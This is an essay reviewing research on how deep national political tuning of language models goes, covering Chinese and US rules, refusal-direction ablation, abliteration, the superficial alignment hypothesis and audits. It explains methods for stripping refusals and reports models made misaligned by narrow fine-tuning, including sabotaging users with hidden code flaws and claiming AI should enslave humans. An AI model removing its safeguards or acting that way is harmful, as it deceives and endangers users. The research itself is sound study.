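# Do National Differences in AI Post-Training Go Deeper Than the Surface?

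## What the claim says and what would count as shallow

Language models from different countries give different answers to some political questions. The standard example is the killing of protesters around Tiananmen Square in June 1989. In *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, Frank (2026) tested small models from Chinese laboratories and Microsoft's Phi-4 on this and similar subjects. Chinese models declined even the plain question "What happened at Tiananmen Square?", while Phi-4 declined only provocative prompts, such as one that opens by calling Xi Jinping an authoritarian dictator.

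A model's nationality predicts less than this pair suggests. When the questions were in Chinese, human reviewers rated 88 percent of answers from the Chinese company Zhipu's GLM-4 as accurate and 59 percent of those from Microsoft's Phi-4-mini as evasive. The language of the question also matters. In *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*, Ko (2026) found that 15 of 17 American, French and Chinese models took different positions on Taiwan in Chinese and in English. Censored models don't always refuse. Frank's reviewers counted no refusals from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B but found Communist Party framing in 94 percent of its answers. Such steering, which tilts an answer towards an approved account through framing, omission or falsehood, is much harder to notice than an open refusal.

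On one view, national differences in AI post-training are shallow because developers everywhere train much the same model on much the same text and then add a thin national layer of refusals and approved answers. This is a narrower version of the superficial alignment hypothesis, which says that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities in its first stage of training and that later training mainly selects a style of answer. Whether the view is right depends a good deal on what "deep" means, and defining the word requires some idea of how developers build these models.

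### How a base model becomes an assistant

The first and largest stage of training a language model is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text from a very large corpus. The resulting base model continues documents, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions, since web pages contain both patterns. Post-training is all the later work that turns the base model into an assistant. It consists of fine-tuning on example answers and reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that score well on some measure of quality. National post-training is the part that varies with the developer's country, namely censorship, political alignment and safety tuning.

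All of these stages change the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Some developers publish these weights, which lets anyone run, inspect and alter the model. Research on what national tuning does inside a model depends on open weights, and most of it uses small models. Frank's nine open models have between 3.8 and 9.4 billion parameters, far fewer than leading models have.

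A model processes text in layers. At each layer it computes a long list of numbers for each piece of text, 4,096 of them in Qwen3-8B. This list is the activation, and one can treat it as a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions. Many concepts and behaviours correspond to a direction in that space, a line along which the activation shifts when the concept is present. To find one, Frank ran 24 prompts on subjects sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party and 24 matched control prompts through a model, averaged the activations of each group, and subtracted one average from the other. Call the result *v*, scaled to length one. An ablation suppresses it while the model is running:

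*h*′ = *h* − α (*h* · *v*) *v*

Here *h* is the activation, *h* · *v* measures its component along *v*, and α sets the strength of the edit. At α = 1 the formula deletes the component exactly. Frank needed a stronger edit on Qwen3-8B, where most refusals survived α = 2, all of them disappeared at α = 8, and the text lost coherence at α = 20. At α = 8 the edit reverses the component's sign and makes it seven times as large, so it pushes the activation strongly in the opposite direction instead of just deleting the component.

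Hobbyists make a similar edit permanent through abliteration, which *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased* (Ko, 2026) studies. They change the weights so that the layers no longer write along the direction linked to refusal, or no longer read from it. The edit adds no new data. People share the results as "uncensored" models.

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to test whether those activations carry particular information. A probe's success alone proves little. Frank's probe perfectly separated sensitive prompts from controls in all nine models, but on Qwen3-8B the same method also perfectly separated food from technology, and even two groups of prompts divided at random. With 48 points in 4,096 dimensions, a flat boundary can produce almost any split. A probe becomes informative when it also works on topics it wasn't trained on.

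### Where national rules act

A government can act on a model's training text, its weights, and the filters around the service. China's rules cover all three.

China's basic rule is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, issued in 2023 by the Cyberspace Administration of China and other agencies. Services open to the public must "adhere to the core socialist values" and must not generate content that incites people to split the country or undermines national unity. Article 17 provides for a security assessment. China's cybersecurity standards committee published criteria for the assessment in March 2024 in a technical document, TC260-003, according to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standardisation. That document was developed into a full national standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements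 for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), in force since 1 November 2025. Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and DeepSeek helped draft it. The standard is formally a recommendation, but it supports the filing and registration of public services.

The standard requires developers to sample each corpus source at random before and after collecting from it, and to drop the source if more than 5 percent of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". They must then filter the remaining content using keywords, classifiers or manual checks. The list of risks starts with violations of socialist core values, including subversion, separatism and harm to the national image, and goes on to include terrorism, pornography, discrimination and infringement of intellectual property. The Standardization Administration of China's *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning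 Data*, a companion standard, deals with training data separately. It became final in April 2025, but CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, had found no public copy of the final text when it published its translation of the draft.

These corpus rules take effect before post-training begins, which complicates the view that national differences are a thin layer added at the end. If a Chinese developer has followed them, its base model was trained on different text than a foreign developer's.

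When training the weights, developers must treat the safety of the output as a main measure of quality, and the standard suggests safety fine-tuning as one method. At least 90 percent of sampled answers must be free of all 31 listed risks. Testers apply this threshold to the model's output before any other processing, so a company cannot pass with a filter alone. A model must also decline questions that are obviously extreme or obviously invite illegal content, and answer all others. Under the reference methods in an appendix, testers draw at least 300 questions from a bank that the model should refuse and 300 from a bank that it should answer. They expect it to refuse at least 95 percent of the first set and at most 5 percent of the second.

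The standard's bank of questions that models should answer must cover China's political system, its history and its heroic martyrs. A model will do badly if it refuses whenever these topics come up or if its answers harm the national image, so the safe course is to give an approved answer. Frank's figures for Alibaba's models look roughly like what such a rule would produce. On prompts in Chinese, Qwen3-8B, from April 2025, refused 25 percent, while two Qwen3.5 models from February 2026 refused none and received the highest possible score for slanted answers. But the older Qwen2.5-7B had refused only 6 percent, each rate is based on 16 prompts, and nothing in the data links the change to the standard.

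Providers must screen what users type with keyword lists or classifiers, employ staff to monitor quality and safety, and set a rule for suspending users who keep entering forbidden content. Most of this runs on the provider's own systems, though models that run on a phone or computer must include a keyword filter. Someone who downloads open weights gets the model as its corpus and tuning made it, without the server's filters. Tests of a Chinese company's website and of its published weights can therefore give different results and both be accurate.

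CSET's *Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards*, an overview from December 2025, traces the rules to the leadership's concern about output that the Communist Party finds objectionable. It says it is unclear how closely companies rushing to release new models will follow them.

The American rules are much more limited. President Trump's Executive Order 14319 of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), applies only to models that federal agencies buy. In it, he urges the government to be hesitant about regulating the private market. Agencies may buy only models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" calls for factual accuracy and open acknowledgement of uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" bars developers from deliberately building partisan judgments into a model's output, unless the user has prompted those judgments or can readily see them.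 The order's example of a dogma is diversity, equity and inclusion. A vendor can meet the requirement to be open about partisan judgments by disclosing documents such as the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's text. If an agency ends a contract because the vendor broke the terms and did not fix the problem, the vendor pays the decommissioning costs.

The detailed guidance followed on 11 December 2025 in OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a memorandum from the White House budget office. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to change their purchasing policies, and the memorandum lapses after two years unless the office decides otherwise. Vendors must supply an acceptable-use policy, a summary of the model and its training, user guides and a channel for complaints. Agencies that want more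 may ask about pretraining and post-training, system prompts, content filters, training done abroad, and any changes the developer made to comply with another government's rules. A truthful answer about those changes would reveal tuning to the Chinese standard. The contract terms do not cover models obtained under a free open-source licence, though OMB wants agencies to check those models before use.

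Unlike its Chinese counterpart, the memorandum contains no question bank or pass rate. Hickok (2026) objects that it lets vendors evaluate themselves and applies little scrutiny to existing contracts. Later in 2026, the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys on behalf of other agencies, tried to put the principles into a standard contract clause. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the March draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (GSA, 2026), would have required contractors to make "commercial efforts" to meet them. GSA published a revision on 17 June under a narrower title about safeguarding data. In July, Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026) still described it as a proposal in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*.

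So these federal rules do very little to make American developers tune their models politically. Comparing "Chinese" with "American" tuning mostly means comparing what the Chinese state demands with what a handful of American companies have chosen.

### Location, removability and reach

"Shallow" can mean that tuning leaves the model's internal representations as they were and changes only the step from representation to answer. Frank describes censorship this way. He divides the process into detecting a sensitive subject, routing it to a policy (answer, refuse, slant) and generating the text, and he argues that post-training mainly changes the routing. Zhipu's GLM-Z1 illustrates this. It gave detailed and accurate answers to all 32 English prompts on sensitive subjects, which shows that the facts were in its weights, but it refused questions in Chinese about Tiananmen, censorship and Hong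 Kong.

Removability is about how little it takes to undo the tuning. A few sentences in the prompt may be enough, or it may take editing one direction in the model's internal representations or a new round of training. A trait that survives one of these methods may still be removed by another.

Reach is how far tuning changes a model's behaviour outside the subject of the tuning. A model trained to repeat the official account of 1989 may have learned only that, or it may also have acquired a broader disposition, such as a readiness to mislead users whenever an authority would prefer it. Frank's results suggest that the reach is narrow. The models that slanted their answers about Tiananmen gave neutral accounts of the shooting of students at Kent State University in Ohio. But both topics are political history, so the comparison is not evidence about how the models write code or carry out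 tasks for customers.

Anyone who dismisses national tuning as a surface layer is claiming that it is shallow in all three senses, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others. Refusal is the clearest example. It corresponds to a direction in the activations, so it is represented inside the model, but because it depends on that one direction, an edit can easily remove it. Representing a subject also doesn't prove that anyone has tuned the model to act on it. Yi-1.5-9B, from the Chinese company 01.AI, refused no political prompts in English, although Frank's probes could identify the sensitive ones from its activations.

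Two traits in one model can also differ in how easily they can be removed. Ko, a member of Taiwan's parliament with a stake in the subject, compared Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next with an abliterated build of it. The edit altered 144 weight matrices and removed every refusal on 1989, but the edited model still affirmed, in English and in both Chinese scripts, that Taiwan is part of the People's Republic of China. This is less surprising given that the makers of such edits derive the refusal direction from harmful and harmless requests and never test it on political positions. A four-sentence system prompt then moved the edited model to between +0.93 and +0.97 on a scale from −1 (Beijing's position) to +1 (Taipei's). Whether the Taiwan answer counts as shallow depends on whether changing it with a prompt, which leaves every weight in place, counts as removing it.

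Removing a refusal does not always restore the facts, either. When Frank ablated the political direction in Qwen3-8B, the model stopped refusing but began to describe Pearl Harbor when asked about Tiananmen. Of 96 answers, 39 percent named the wrong event and 1 percent were accurate. Post-training had evidently affected more than the last step before the answer, which counts against shallowness of location in this model, even though the refusals were easy to stop.

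A trait with narrow reach can also be hard to remove. Ko gave NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Bolt, an American model, the statement that Taiwan is part of the People's Republic and measured the probability of a "yes". It was 0.91 when the statement was in Simplified characters, the script of mainland China, and 0.06 when the same sentence was in Traditional characters, the script of Taiwan. Similar statements about Japan, New Zealand and South Korea showed no gap between the scripts, so the effect is confined to this subject. Yet abliteration hardly changed the model's position, and an attempt to cancel the gap by editing activations failed.

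Post-training may not be the source of the differences. Ko found that in 740,000 Chinese web documents, passages about Taiwan in Simplified characters used Beijing's terms 3.7 times as often as passages in Traditional characters, which suggests the source is the pretraining corpus. But NVIDIA also lists post-training data generated by models from Chinese developers, so the cause remains open. The experiment covers two model families, both compressed to about 2 bits per weight, and larger or uncompressed models may behave differently.

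### What "the same underneath" can mean

The other half of the claim is that models from all countries are alike beneath their tuning. This can be literally true when a developer post-trains weights that someone else has published, because whatever the developer leaves unchanged, including any faults, is identical in both models. Ko's pairs are an extreme case. The original and the abliterated Bolt differ only in 100 tensors, or blocks of weights.

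Developers can also train base models separately and end up with similar ones, because they use similar methods and draw their training data from the same web. These models won't necessarily share a fault, so researchers have to measure how similar they are. Distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, falls between reusing a base model and separately training a similar one. It can pass on habits of answering without copying any weights.

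A test that can detect reused weights may not detect whether two models are organised similarly. Frank took the political direction from Qwen3-8B and applied it to GLM-4-9B. It was almost unrelated to GLM's own political direction (a cosine of 0.004, where 1 would mean that the two coincide), and refusals fell only from 5 of 48 prompts to 4. Frank concludes that each laboratory's routing is specific to that laboratory. The result is consistent with separately trained weights, but it is weak evidence that the two models are organised differently, because training from scratch gives each model its own more or less arbitrary coordinates. Two models could therefore arrange the same concepts in the same way and still fail this test.

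The distinction matters most to people who use models from different countries to guard against errors. A ministry might run an American and a Chinese model side by side and act only when they agree. This protects the ministry only if the models don't share the cause of the failure. The chance that both models err equals the product of their error rates only if the errors are independent, and a shared ancestor or shared training data can make them strongly correlated. If national tuning affects answers about 1989 and little else, it offers no protection against a security flaw that both models reproduce from the same web pages.

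Even on the subjects where national tuning is strongest, the developer's country can be a poor predictor of a model's answers. When asked about Taiwan in Simplified characters, NVIDIA's Bolt and Alibaba's Qwen both answer that it is part of the People's Republic. A user who thinks this is wrong will get the same answer after switching from the Chinese model to the American one.

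## General experiments on how deep post-training goes

Whether Chinese and American models differ only on the surface depends partly on how much post-training of any kind can change a model. Researchers have studied this question since 2023, mostly with small open models and tasks such as arithmetic, coding and refusing dangerous requests. None of the experiments in this section varied the developer's country, so they apply to national differences in post-training only by analogy.

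### The superficial alignment hypothesis

The hypothesis comes from *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023), a paper about a single model. The researchers fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter base model from Meta's LLaMa family on 1,000 prompts and answers, with no reinforcement learning. Three quarters of the examples came from sites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, and the researchers wrote most of the others by hand. Crowd workers then compared the resulting model, also called LIMA, with other models on 300 new prompts. These included GPT-4 and DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. The workers judged LIMA's answer at least as good as GPT-4's in 43 percent of cases and at least as good as DaVinci003's in 65 percent. LIMA also did better than a version of the same base model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples.

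The researchers hypothesize that alignment teaches a model which "subdistribution of formats" to use with people. On this view, a base model can already produce many kinds of text, including helpful answers, and post-training teaches it to respond with those.

Only 13 of LIMA's 1,000 training examples dealt with toxic or malicious requests, but they taught it to refuse harmful requests, though unreliably. It gave safe answers to 80 percent of 30 sensitive test prompts but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent, and it failed more often when the intent was implicit.

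Preference ratings test this only indirectly, since they measure how much people like an answer. The hypothesis also concerns knowledge and ability and barely covers dispositions, a gap that matters a good deal for national tuning. A base model was trained on plenty of propaganda and lies, so it needs no new knowledge to start producing them. Post-training could therefore change how a model behaves across many subjects even if the hypothesis is entirely correct.

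According to *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026), later work supports the hypothesis in three ways. Some researchers show, as the LIMA team did, that a few examples are enough to adapt a model. Others show that training a few parameters is enough. LoRA, a common method, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small added matrices that amount to less than 1 percent of the model. Others change no weights and get a base model to follow instructions with a well-designed prompt.

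### Measuring superficiality as program length

These arguments look unrelated, and "knowledge" and "superficial" are vague enough that critics and defenders can talk past each other. Vergara-Browne and colleagues propose a common unit, the length of a computer program. Take a task *T*, such as solving school mathematics problems, and a target performance δ, such as 90 percent correct. The complexity of the task is the length of the shortest program *P* that reaches the target:

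*C*(*T*, δ) = min { length(*P*) : score(*P*) ≥ δ }

Now let the program use a model with weights θ, without counting the weights towards its length:

*C*(*T*, δ | θ) = min { length(*P*) : score(*P* with θ) ≥ δ }

The difference between the two is the information the model contains about the task. In these terms, the superficial alignment hypothesis is that the first quantity is large and the second is small for many tasks of practical interest. Nobody can compute either quantity exactly, so the researchers build programs that work and measure their length, which gives an upper limit on the second. Their programs contain compressed training examples, compressed added weights or a compressed prompt, so each of the three kinds of support is a way of looking for a short program.

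They tried this on the 3-billion-parameter SmolLM3 and the 7-billion and 32-billion versions of Olmo 3, all of which have public training data. Before adaptation, the pretrained models solved between 2.6 and 29.6 percent of the problems in GSM8K, a standard set of school mathematics problems. A 4,358-bit program (about 545 bytes) raised the larger Olmo's score to 72.2 percent. With 151 kilobytes, the size of an ordinary image file, it reached 78.4 percent. For translation from English to French, a 3,992-bit program raised the smaller Olmo's score on BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations, from 22.6 to 34.4.

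However, the pretrained SmolLM3 needed a program of about 6.2 gigabytes to reach its best GSM8K score, 58.4 percent. After post-training, it reached 82.8 percent, and adding more than about 10,000 bits to the program hardly changed the score. On this account, post-training makes it easy to reach strong performance that pretraining already made possible. But the developers of both model families had included training data for GSM8K in post-training, which the researchers acknowledge could explain part of the effect.

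The target δ also lets the researchers answer an objection. Raghavendra and colleagues (2024) and Lambert (2025) had pointed out that performance often keeps improving long after the first few examples, which seems to count against the hypothesis if "superficial" means that a little tuning achieves all the gains. With a definition that includes the target, a task can need little adaptation to reach 70 percent and a great deal to reach 95 percent. The researchers decline to name a cutoff below which adaptation counts as superficial.

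Program length is closest to a measure of how easily a trained behavior can be removed. Ko shifted Qwen's answers on Taiwan with a four-sentence prompt, which is a very short program. But length tells us little about how widely a behavior affects a model's answers. An instruction to put the state's interests before the user's would fit in a hundred bytes and could affect answers on almost any topic.

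### What a change to the last layer can recover

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, looked at location. A language model's layers turn the text so far into a final activation *h*. One last matrix *W* then turns *h* into a score for every possible next token, a token being a word or part of a word. The researchers froze everything in the base model except this matrix, to which they added a correction Δ*W*:

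scores = (*W* + Δ*W*) *h*

They trained Δ*W* by distillation to bring the base model's predictions as close as possible to those of its post-trained version. Because the layers don't change, Δ*W* can change which words the model picks but not how it processes the text. The researchers call whatever it captures "superficial knowledge".

The table gives their results for Llama 2, an American model from 2023, with the 7-billion-parameter version before the slash and the 13-billion-parameter version after it.

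| Test | Base model | Base model with corrected last layer | Post-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics solved (GSM8K) | 3.7% / 6.6% | 14.0% / 22.6% | 23.0% / 32.4% |
| Answers both true and informative (TruthfulQA) | 34% / 23% | 66% / 55% | 68% / 71% |
| Toxicity score (Toxigen) | 0.77 / 0.85 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Harm score (AdvBench, where 1 means no harmful answers) | 3.84 / 4.34 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 |

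The correction reproduced the whole effect of post-training on safety and toxicity. It recovered 53 percent of the gain in mathematics in the smaller model and 62 percent in the larger. It recovered nearly all of the gain in truthfulness in the smaller model but two thirds in the larger.

In one of the researchers' examples, the new last layer carried over the layout of a good answer but not all of the arithmetic. Asked for the total cost of some pastries, the base model added up the prices per dozen and ignored the quantities. With the new last layer, it set out the steps in the same orderly way as the post-trained model and got the three subtotals right, but then added $204, $160 and $330 and got $894. The post-trained model gave the correct total, $694.

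In the same experiments, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the smaller Llama 2 base model on LIMA's examples, and its harm score rose from 3.84 to 4.63. The original LIMA test used a much larger model and milder prompts, so the two results don't strictly conflict, but a thousand good examples evidently don't make every base model safe.

This shows that a shallow change is enough to make a model refuse harmful requests. It doesn't show that developers' training makes its changes in the same place, since ordinary post-training can alter every layer. Vergara-Browne and colleagues object that retraining the last layer gives programs that are neither short nor accurate, and they see no reason to limit superficial knowledge to what a linear layer can read out. A skill might need changes in several layers and still take very little information to bring out.

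### Safety tuning and the first few tokens

Another way to look for shallowness is along the length of the answer. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, from Meta and Google, with their own base models. They paired 330 harmful requests with harmful answers, and at each position *k* in the answer they asked both versions of a model for the probabilities of the next token. They then computed the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are:

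*D*(*k*) = Σ *p*(*v*) log [ *p*(*v*) / *q*(*v*) ]

Here *p*(*v*) is the probability the post-trained model gives to token *v*, *q*(*v*) is the base model's probability, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The result is zero when the two distributions are identical. In both model families, the result was high at the first few tokens and much lower afterwards.

Those first tokens are mostly stock phrases. The tuned Llama opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1 percent of cases. Such openings also make base models much less likely to give harmful answers. The Llama base model gave harmful answers to 68.6 percent of the requests, but only 2.1 percent when the researchers started its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot". For the Gemma base model, the rate fell from 85.4 to 1.0 percent. A base model already learns how refusals continue from its training data, so post-training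 only has to make it start with one.

The researchers also explain why training would stop there. People who write example answers don't begin with harmful instructions and then change their minds. In reinforcement learning the model gets rewards for answers it has produced itself, and once it reliably opens with a refusal it almost never produces the other kind. Training therefore puts very little pressure on anything after the opening. Take an extreme case, in which *h* is a harmful answer to a request *x* and *h*₁ is its first token:

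*p*(*h* | *x*) = *p*(*h*₁ | *x*) × *p*(rest of *h* | *x*, *h*₁)

If training drives the first factor to zero, the product is zero and the model looks perfectly safe, even if the second factor is still 1.

To remedy this, they wrote 256 of the missing examples, in which an answer starts out harmful and then breaks off into a refusal, and trained the tuned Llama further on them. During this training, the refusal came at once half the time and after 1 to 100 harmful tokens the other half. They mixed in ordinary requests to keep the model useful. The model then diverged much more from the base model at later positions, while its win rate on a test of general helpfulness fell only from 51.8 to 49.5 percent. The tuning became more robust, though deliberate training on harmful data could still weaken it.

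So the shallowness Qi and colleagues found comes largely from what the training examples contain, and better examples can reduce it. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) supports this with a different method, which presents the training material in stages. Across three models, the method's total suppression of unsafe answers was about three times as strong as that of standard preference training, which uses pairs of better and worse answers. Between tokens 20 and 100, average suppression rose from 3.3 to 9.0. This result covers one new procedure and doesn't show how many developers train this way.

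*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) limits the finding in a different way. Its researchers inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn at various depths in an answer and examined the model's activations there. The further a harmful answer had gone, the more easily they could tell it from a harmless one. Activations at the answer's own tokens showed this difference much less clearly. This suggests that a model may continue to represent harm long after its tuning has stopped affecting its choice of words. If so, "a few tokens deep" describes the model's output probabilities much better than its internal representations.

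### Narrow training that changes broad conduct

The most striking evidence that post-training is not shallow is emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow task makes it behave badly on unrelated ones. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw and didn't mention it. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80 percent of the time on new coding tasks. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, it also gave misaligned answers 20 percent of the time, such as asserting that AI should enslave humans or giving users dangerous advice. The original GPT-4o never did this on the same questions. When the newer GPT-4.1 was fine-tuned in the same way, the rate was about 50 percent.

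The control experiments narrow down the cause. Training on secure code didn't have this effect, and neither did training the model to stop refusing harmful requests. The same flawed code didn't have it either when the user in the training example had asked for that code. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues' original 2025 paper, a context such as a security class was enough to prevent the problem. The researchers infer that the effect depends on the intent the training data imply. The model seems to have learned something about the character of an assistant that quietly sabotages its users, as well as about the code.

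The models trained on insecure code mostly kept refusing openly harmful requests, so a tester who looked only at refusals could have concluded that nothing had changed. Refusal and general disposition are evidently separate enough that evidence about one can mislead about the other. This is a problem for anyone who wants to judge national tuning by counting the topics a model refuses to discuss.

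Betley and colleagues also found the effect when they fine-tuned a base model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, so it doesn't depend on earlier safety training. Because the base model answered everything in code, they had to put their questions inside a programming task, and some answers were hard to classify. Other groups have since produced the effect by fine-tuning Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, ranging from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and similar data. Both Chinese and American models are therefore susceptible, though these studies weren't designed to compare countries.

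Turner and colleagues (2025) got the effect by adding a single rank-1 matrix, about the smallest change that LoRA allows. A change involving very few parameters can therefore affect a model's behavior on subjects that the training never mentioned. This undercuts an easy inference from the superficial alignment hypothesis, that a small change to the parameters has only superficial effects.

Emergent misalignment is broad, but it may also be fairly easy to undo. Wang and colleagues (2025) found that it appeared only when at least 75 percent of the code examples were insecure, and that a small amount of further training on harmless examples reduced it considerably in the models they tested. They traced it to internal features, including one for a "toxic persona".

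The effect also varies a lot from one question to the next, and is strongest when a question resembles the training data in format. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that activations recorded before the narrow training, even those of the pretrained model, could predict some of the variation in later alignment scores. It also found that the training shifted activations in similar ways on the training prompts and the test questions. So part of what looks like a new disposition may be an existing tendency that the training strengthened.

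Training data can give a model a trait that nothing in the data appears to express. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (2026), researchers had a misaligned version of GPT-4.1 generate sequences of numbers. They threw out any sequence containing one of 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Training on the remaining sequences could still make a model misaligned, even though a developer screening them for objectionable content would find nothing to remove.

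### Traces that narrow training leaves inside a model

If narrow training can change behavior this broadly, we would expect to see signs of it in the activations. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran 10,000 random web texts through models before and after fine-tuning. They recorded middle-layer activations at the first five tokens of each text, subtracted the pre-fine-tuning activations from the post-fine-tuning ones, and averaged the differences. This kind of comparison is called model diffing.

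The texts were unrelated to the fine-tuning, but the average difference still reflected the subject of the fine-tuning. For a model that had learned false facts about baking cakes, the difference corresponded to words such as "culinary". When the researchers added the difference back into the model's activations and asked for a joke about a quantum physicist, the model began writing a cake recipe.

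They tested the method on 33 fine-tuned models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters, using GPT-5 as an investigator that didn't know what the training had been. When GPT-5 had the activation differences and could ask the models five questions, it identified the general purpose of the training in 91 percent of cases. That fell to 39 percent when it had 50 questions but no activation differences. Narrow fine-tuning clearly changes more than the last step before the answer, since it alters how the model processes unrelated text from the first few words.

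But the researchers warn against generalising from this. They think the traces are a form of overfitting. Every training example shares a theme, so the model can lower its error by keeping that theme active all the time. When they added an equal amount of ordinary web text to the training data for models taught false facts, the investigator could no longer reliably identify the purpose of the training. In some models the extra text also weakened the false belief itself, most of all in a small Llama. Broad training of the kind that turns a base model into an assistant left few or no traces.

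This also matters for emergent misalignment, because most of those experiments use equally narrow data. Commercial post-training mixes material on many subjects. If a developer blends a few thousand examples about Taiwan or 1989 into that mixture, the method might well find nothing even if the tuning had changed the model's representations.

### What pretraining fixes in place

The experiments described so far change a model after pretraining. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) changed the pretraining text instead. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without biology documents that could help someone make a weapon. A keyword list flagged any document with two or more suspect terms. In one version, the researchers removed all the flagged documents, about 8 percent of the pretraining corpus. In another, a classifier reviewed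 part of the flagged material and restored some of it.

The filtered models did poorly on questions about the missing biology and about as well as before on everything else. Further training on up to 300 million tokens of relevant text, over 10,000 steps, did not readily restore the knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues report that the filtered models were more than ten times as resistant to such training as the best post-training safeguards they compared, and note that earlier safeguards typically failed within a few hundred steps. The contrast fits a description they quote from Jain and colleagues (2023), who found that fine-tuning usually puts a thin "wrapper" over abilities that remain underneath. Removing the wrapper can expose those abilities again, but it cannot expose knowledge the model never learned. Filtered models could still use the information when someone supplied it in the prompt,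 so they lacked the knowledge but not the ability to apply it.

China's standard for training data calls for roughly this kind of filter, using keyword lists and classifiers. If a developer thoroughly filtered out the events of 1989, the model could not give the facts even after its refusals were removed. Frank got accurate English answers from Zhipu's GLM-Z1, so any filtering of that model's training data was far from complete.

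It is much less clear whether filtering works as well on dispositions. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) only hypothesizes that its results on dangerous capabilities would extend to traits such as a tendency towards misalignment. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tests something similar. Adding favourable text about AI to the pretraining corpus improved the model's conduct, and post-training reduced this improvement but did not erase it. Also filtering out existing discussion of AI made the base models do slightly better still on tests of misalignment, but this extra gain was largely gone after post-training. For this kind of trait, adding text to the corpus therefore seems to matter more than filtering it.

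### What carries over to national tuning

Of the general findings, those on refusal apply best to national differences. The explanation that Qi and colleagues give for shallow safety tuning doesn't depend on what the model is refusing. Chinese developers teaching a model to decline questions about separatism face the same gap in their training examples as American developers teaching it to decline questions about bombs. The Chinese standard's refusal test gives developers no obvious reason to train deeper refusals, because a model that opens with a refusal already passes. Political refusals are therefore probably shallow in much the same way, unless the developer has taken steps to prevent it.

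Measurements of how models respond to harmful requests don't establish whether a slanted answer, such as an approved account of 1989, depends on its opening words or on changes throughout. An official-sounding first sentence might be enough to produce the rest, since a base model is trained on plenty of official prose and can continue it. The model may also have learned the slant from its pretraining corpus, before post-training.

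Reach is the hardest to judge. Training a model to mislead users about history without telling them is somewhat like training it to secretly insert flaws into their code. But in the experiments, the flawed examples made up most or all of the narrow training data, and they implied an assistant that meant harm. Political examples are probably a small part of any commercial training mixture. The model may also treat them as ordinary journalism or civics, which would imply no malice. Both considerations make a broad change of character less likely but don't rule it out.

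Model size is a further complication, because emergent misalignment was nearly absent from weaker models and generally grew with size. Most direct evidence on national tuning comes from models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. Even if political tuning has no visible effect on other behavior in models of that size, it could still have one in the much larger models that companies deploy. A proper test would be to post-train one large base model twice on the same broad mixture, once with the political examples and once without, and compare the results on unrelated tasks.

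## Audits of what models from different countries say

Most evidence on national tuning comes from an easier kind of study, the audit, in which researchers ask many models the same questions and compare the answers. Audits can cover thousands of questions and include models whose weights are private. But they only record the output text, and some of that text may not come from the model.

### Hosted services and open weights

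Answers from a company's website or API (the interface that lets other programs query a model) usually depend on filters and a system prompt as well as the model's weights. Open weights come without those filters or that system prompt.

How deep national tuning goes depends only on the model's weights. If a server uses a keyword list to block every question about 1989, the block works the same way whatever the model has learned. A developer with a strict filter might even tune the model less, since the filter leaves less to do in training.

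It is hard to tell from outside whether a response reflects a model's weights or a filter on the server. In the Taiwan benchmark, Ko sent ten questions to 17 models through OpenRouter, a broker that passes requests on to various hosts. For some questions, including "Is Taiwan a country?", Alibaba's Qwen3 Max returned only an error code, which Ko attributes to a filter on the server. For others, it answered that Taiwan is "an inalienable part of China". Only the answers are evidence about Qwen's weights, but they also passed through OpenRouter and a host.

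### Refusal and omission across three political systems

Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, compared seven American models, three Chinese, two Russian, one French and one Israeli. They used the prompt "Tell me about" to ask each model about 2,371 politicians, diplomats, activists and military figures, in whichever of the six official UN languages it supported. Of the 156,486 answers, 3.3 percent were refusals. Another 8.8 percent didn't match the person's Wikipedia page, and the researchers set these aside as hallucinations.

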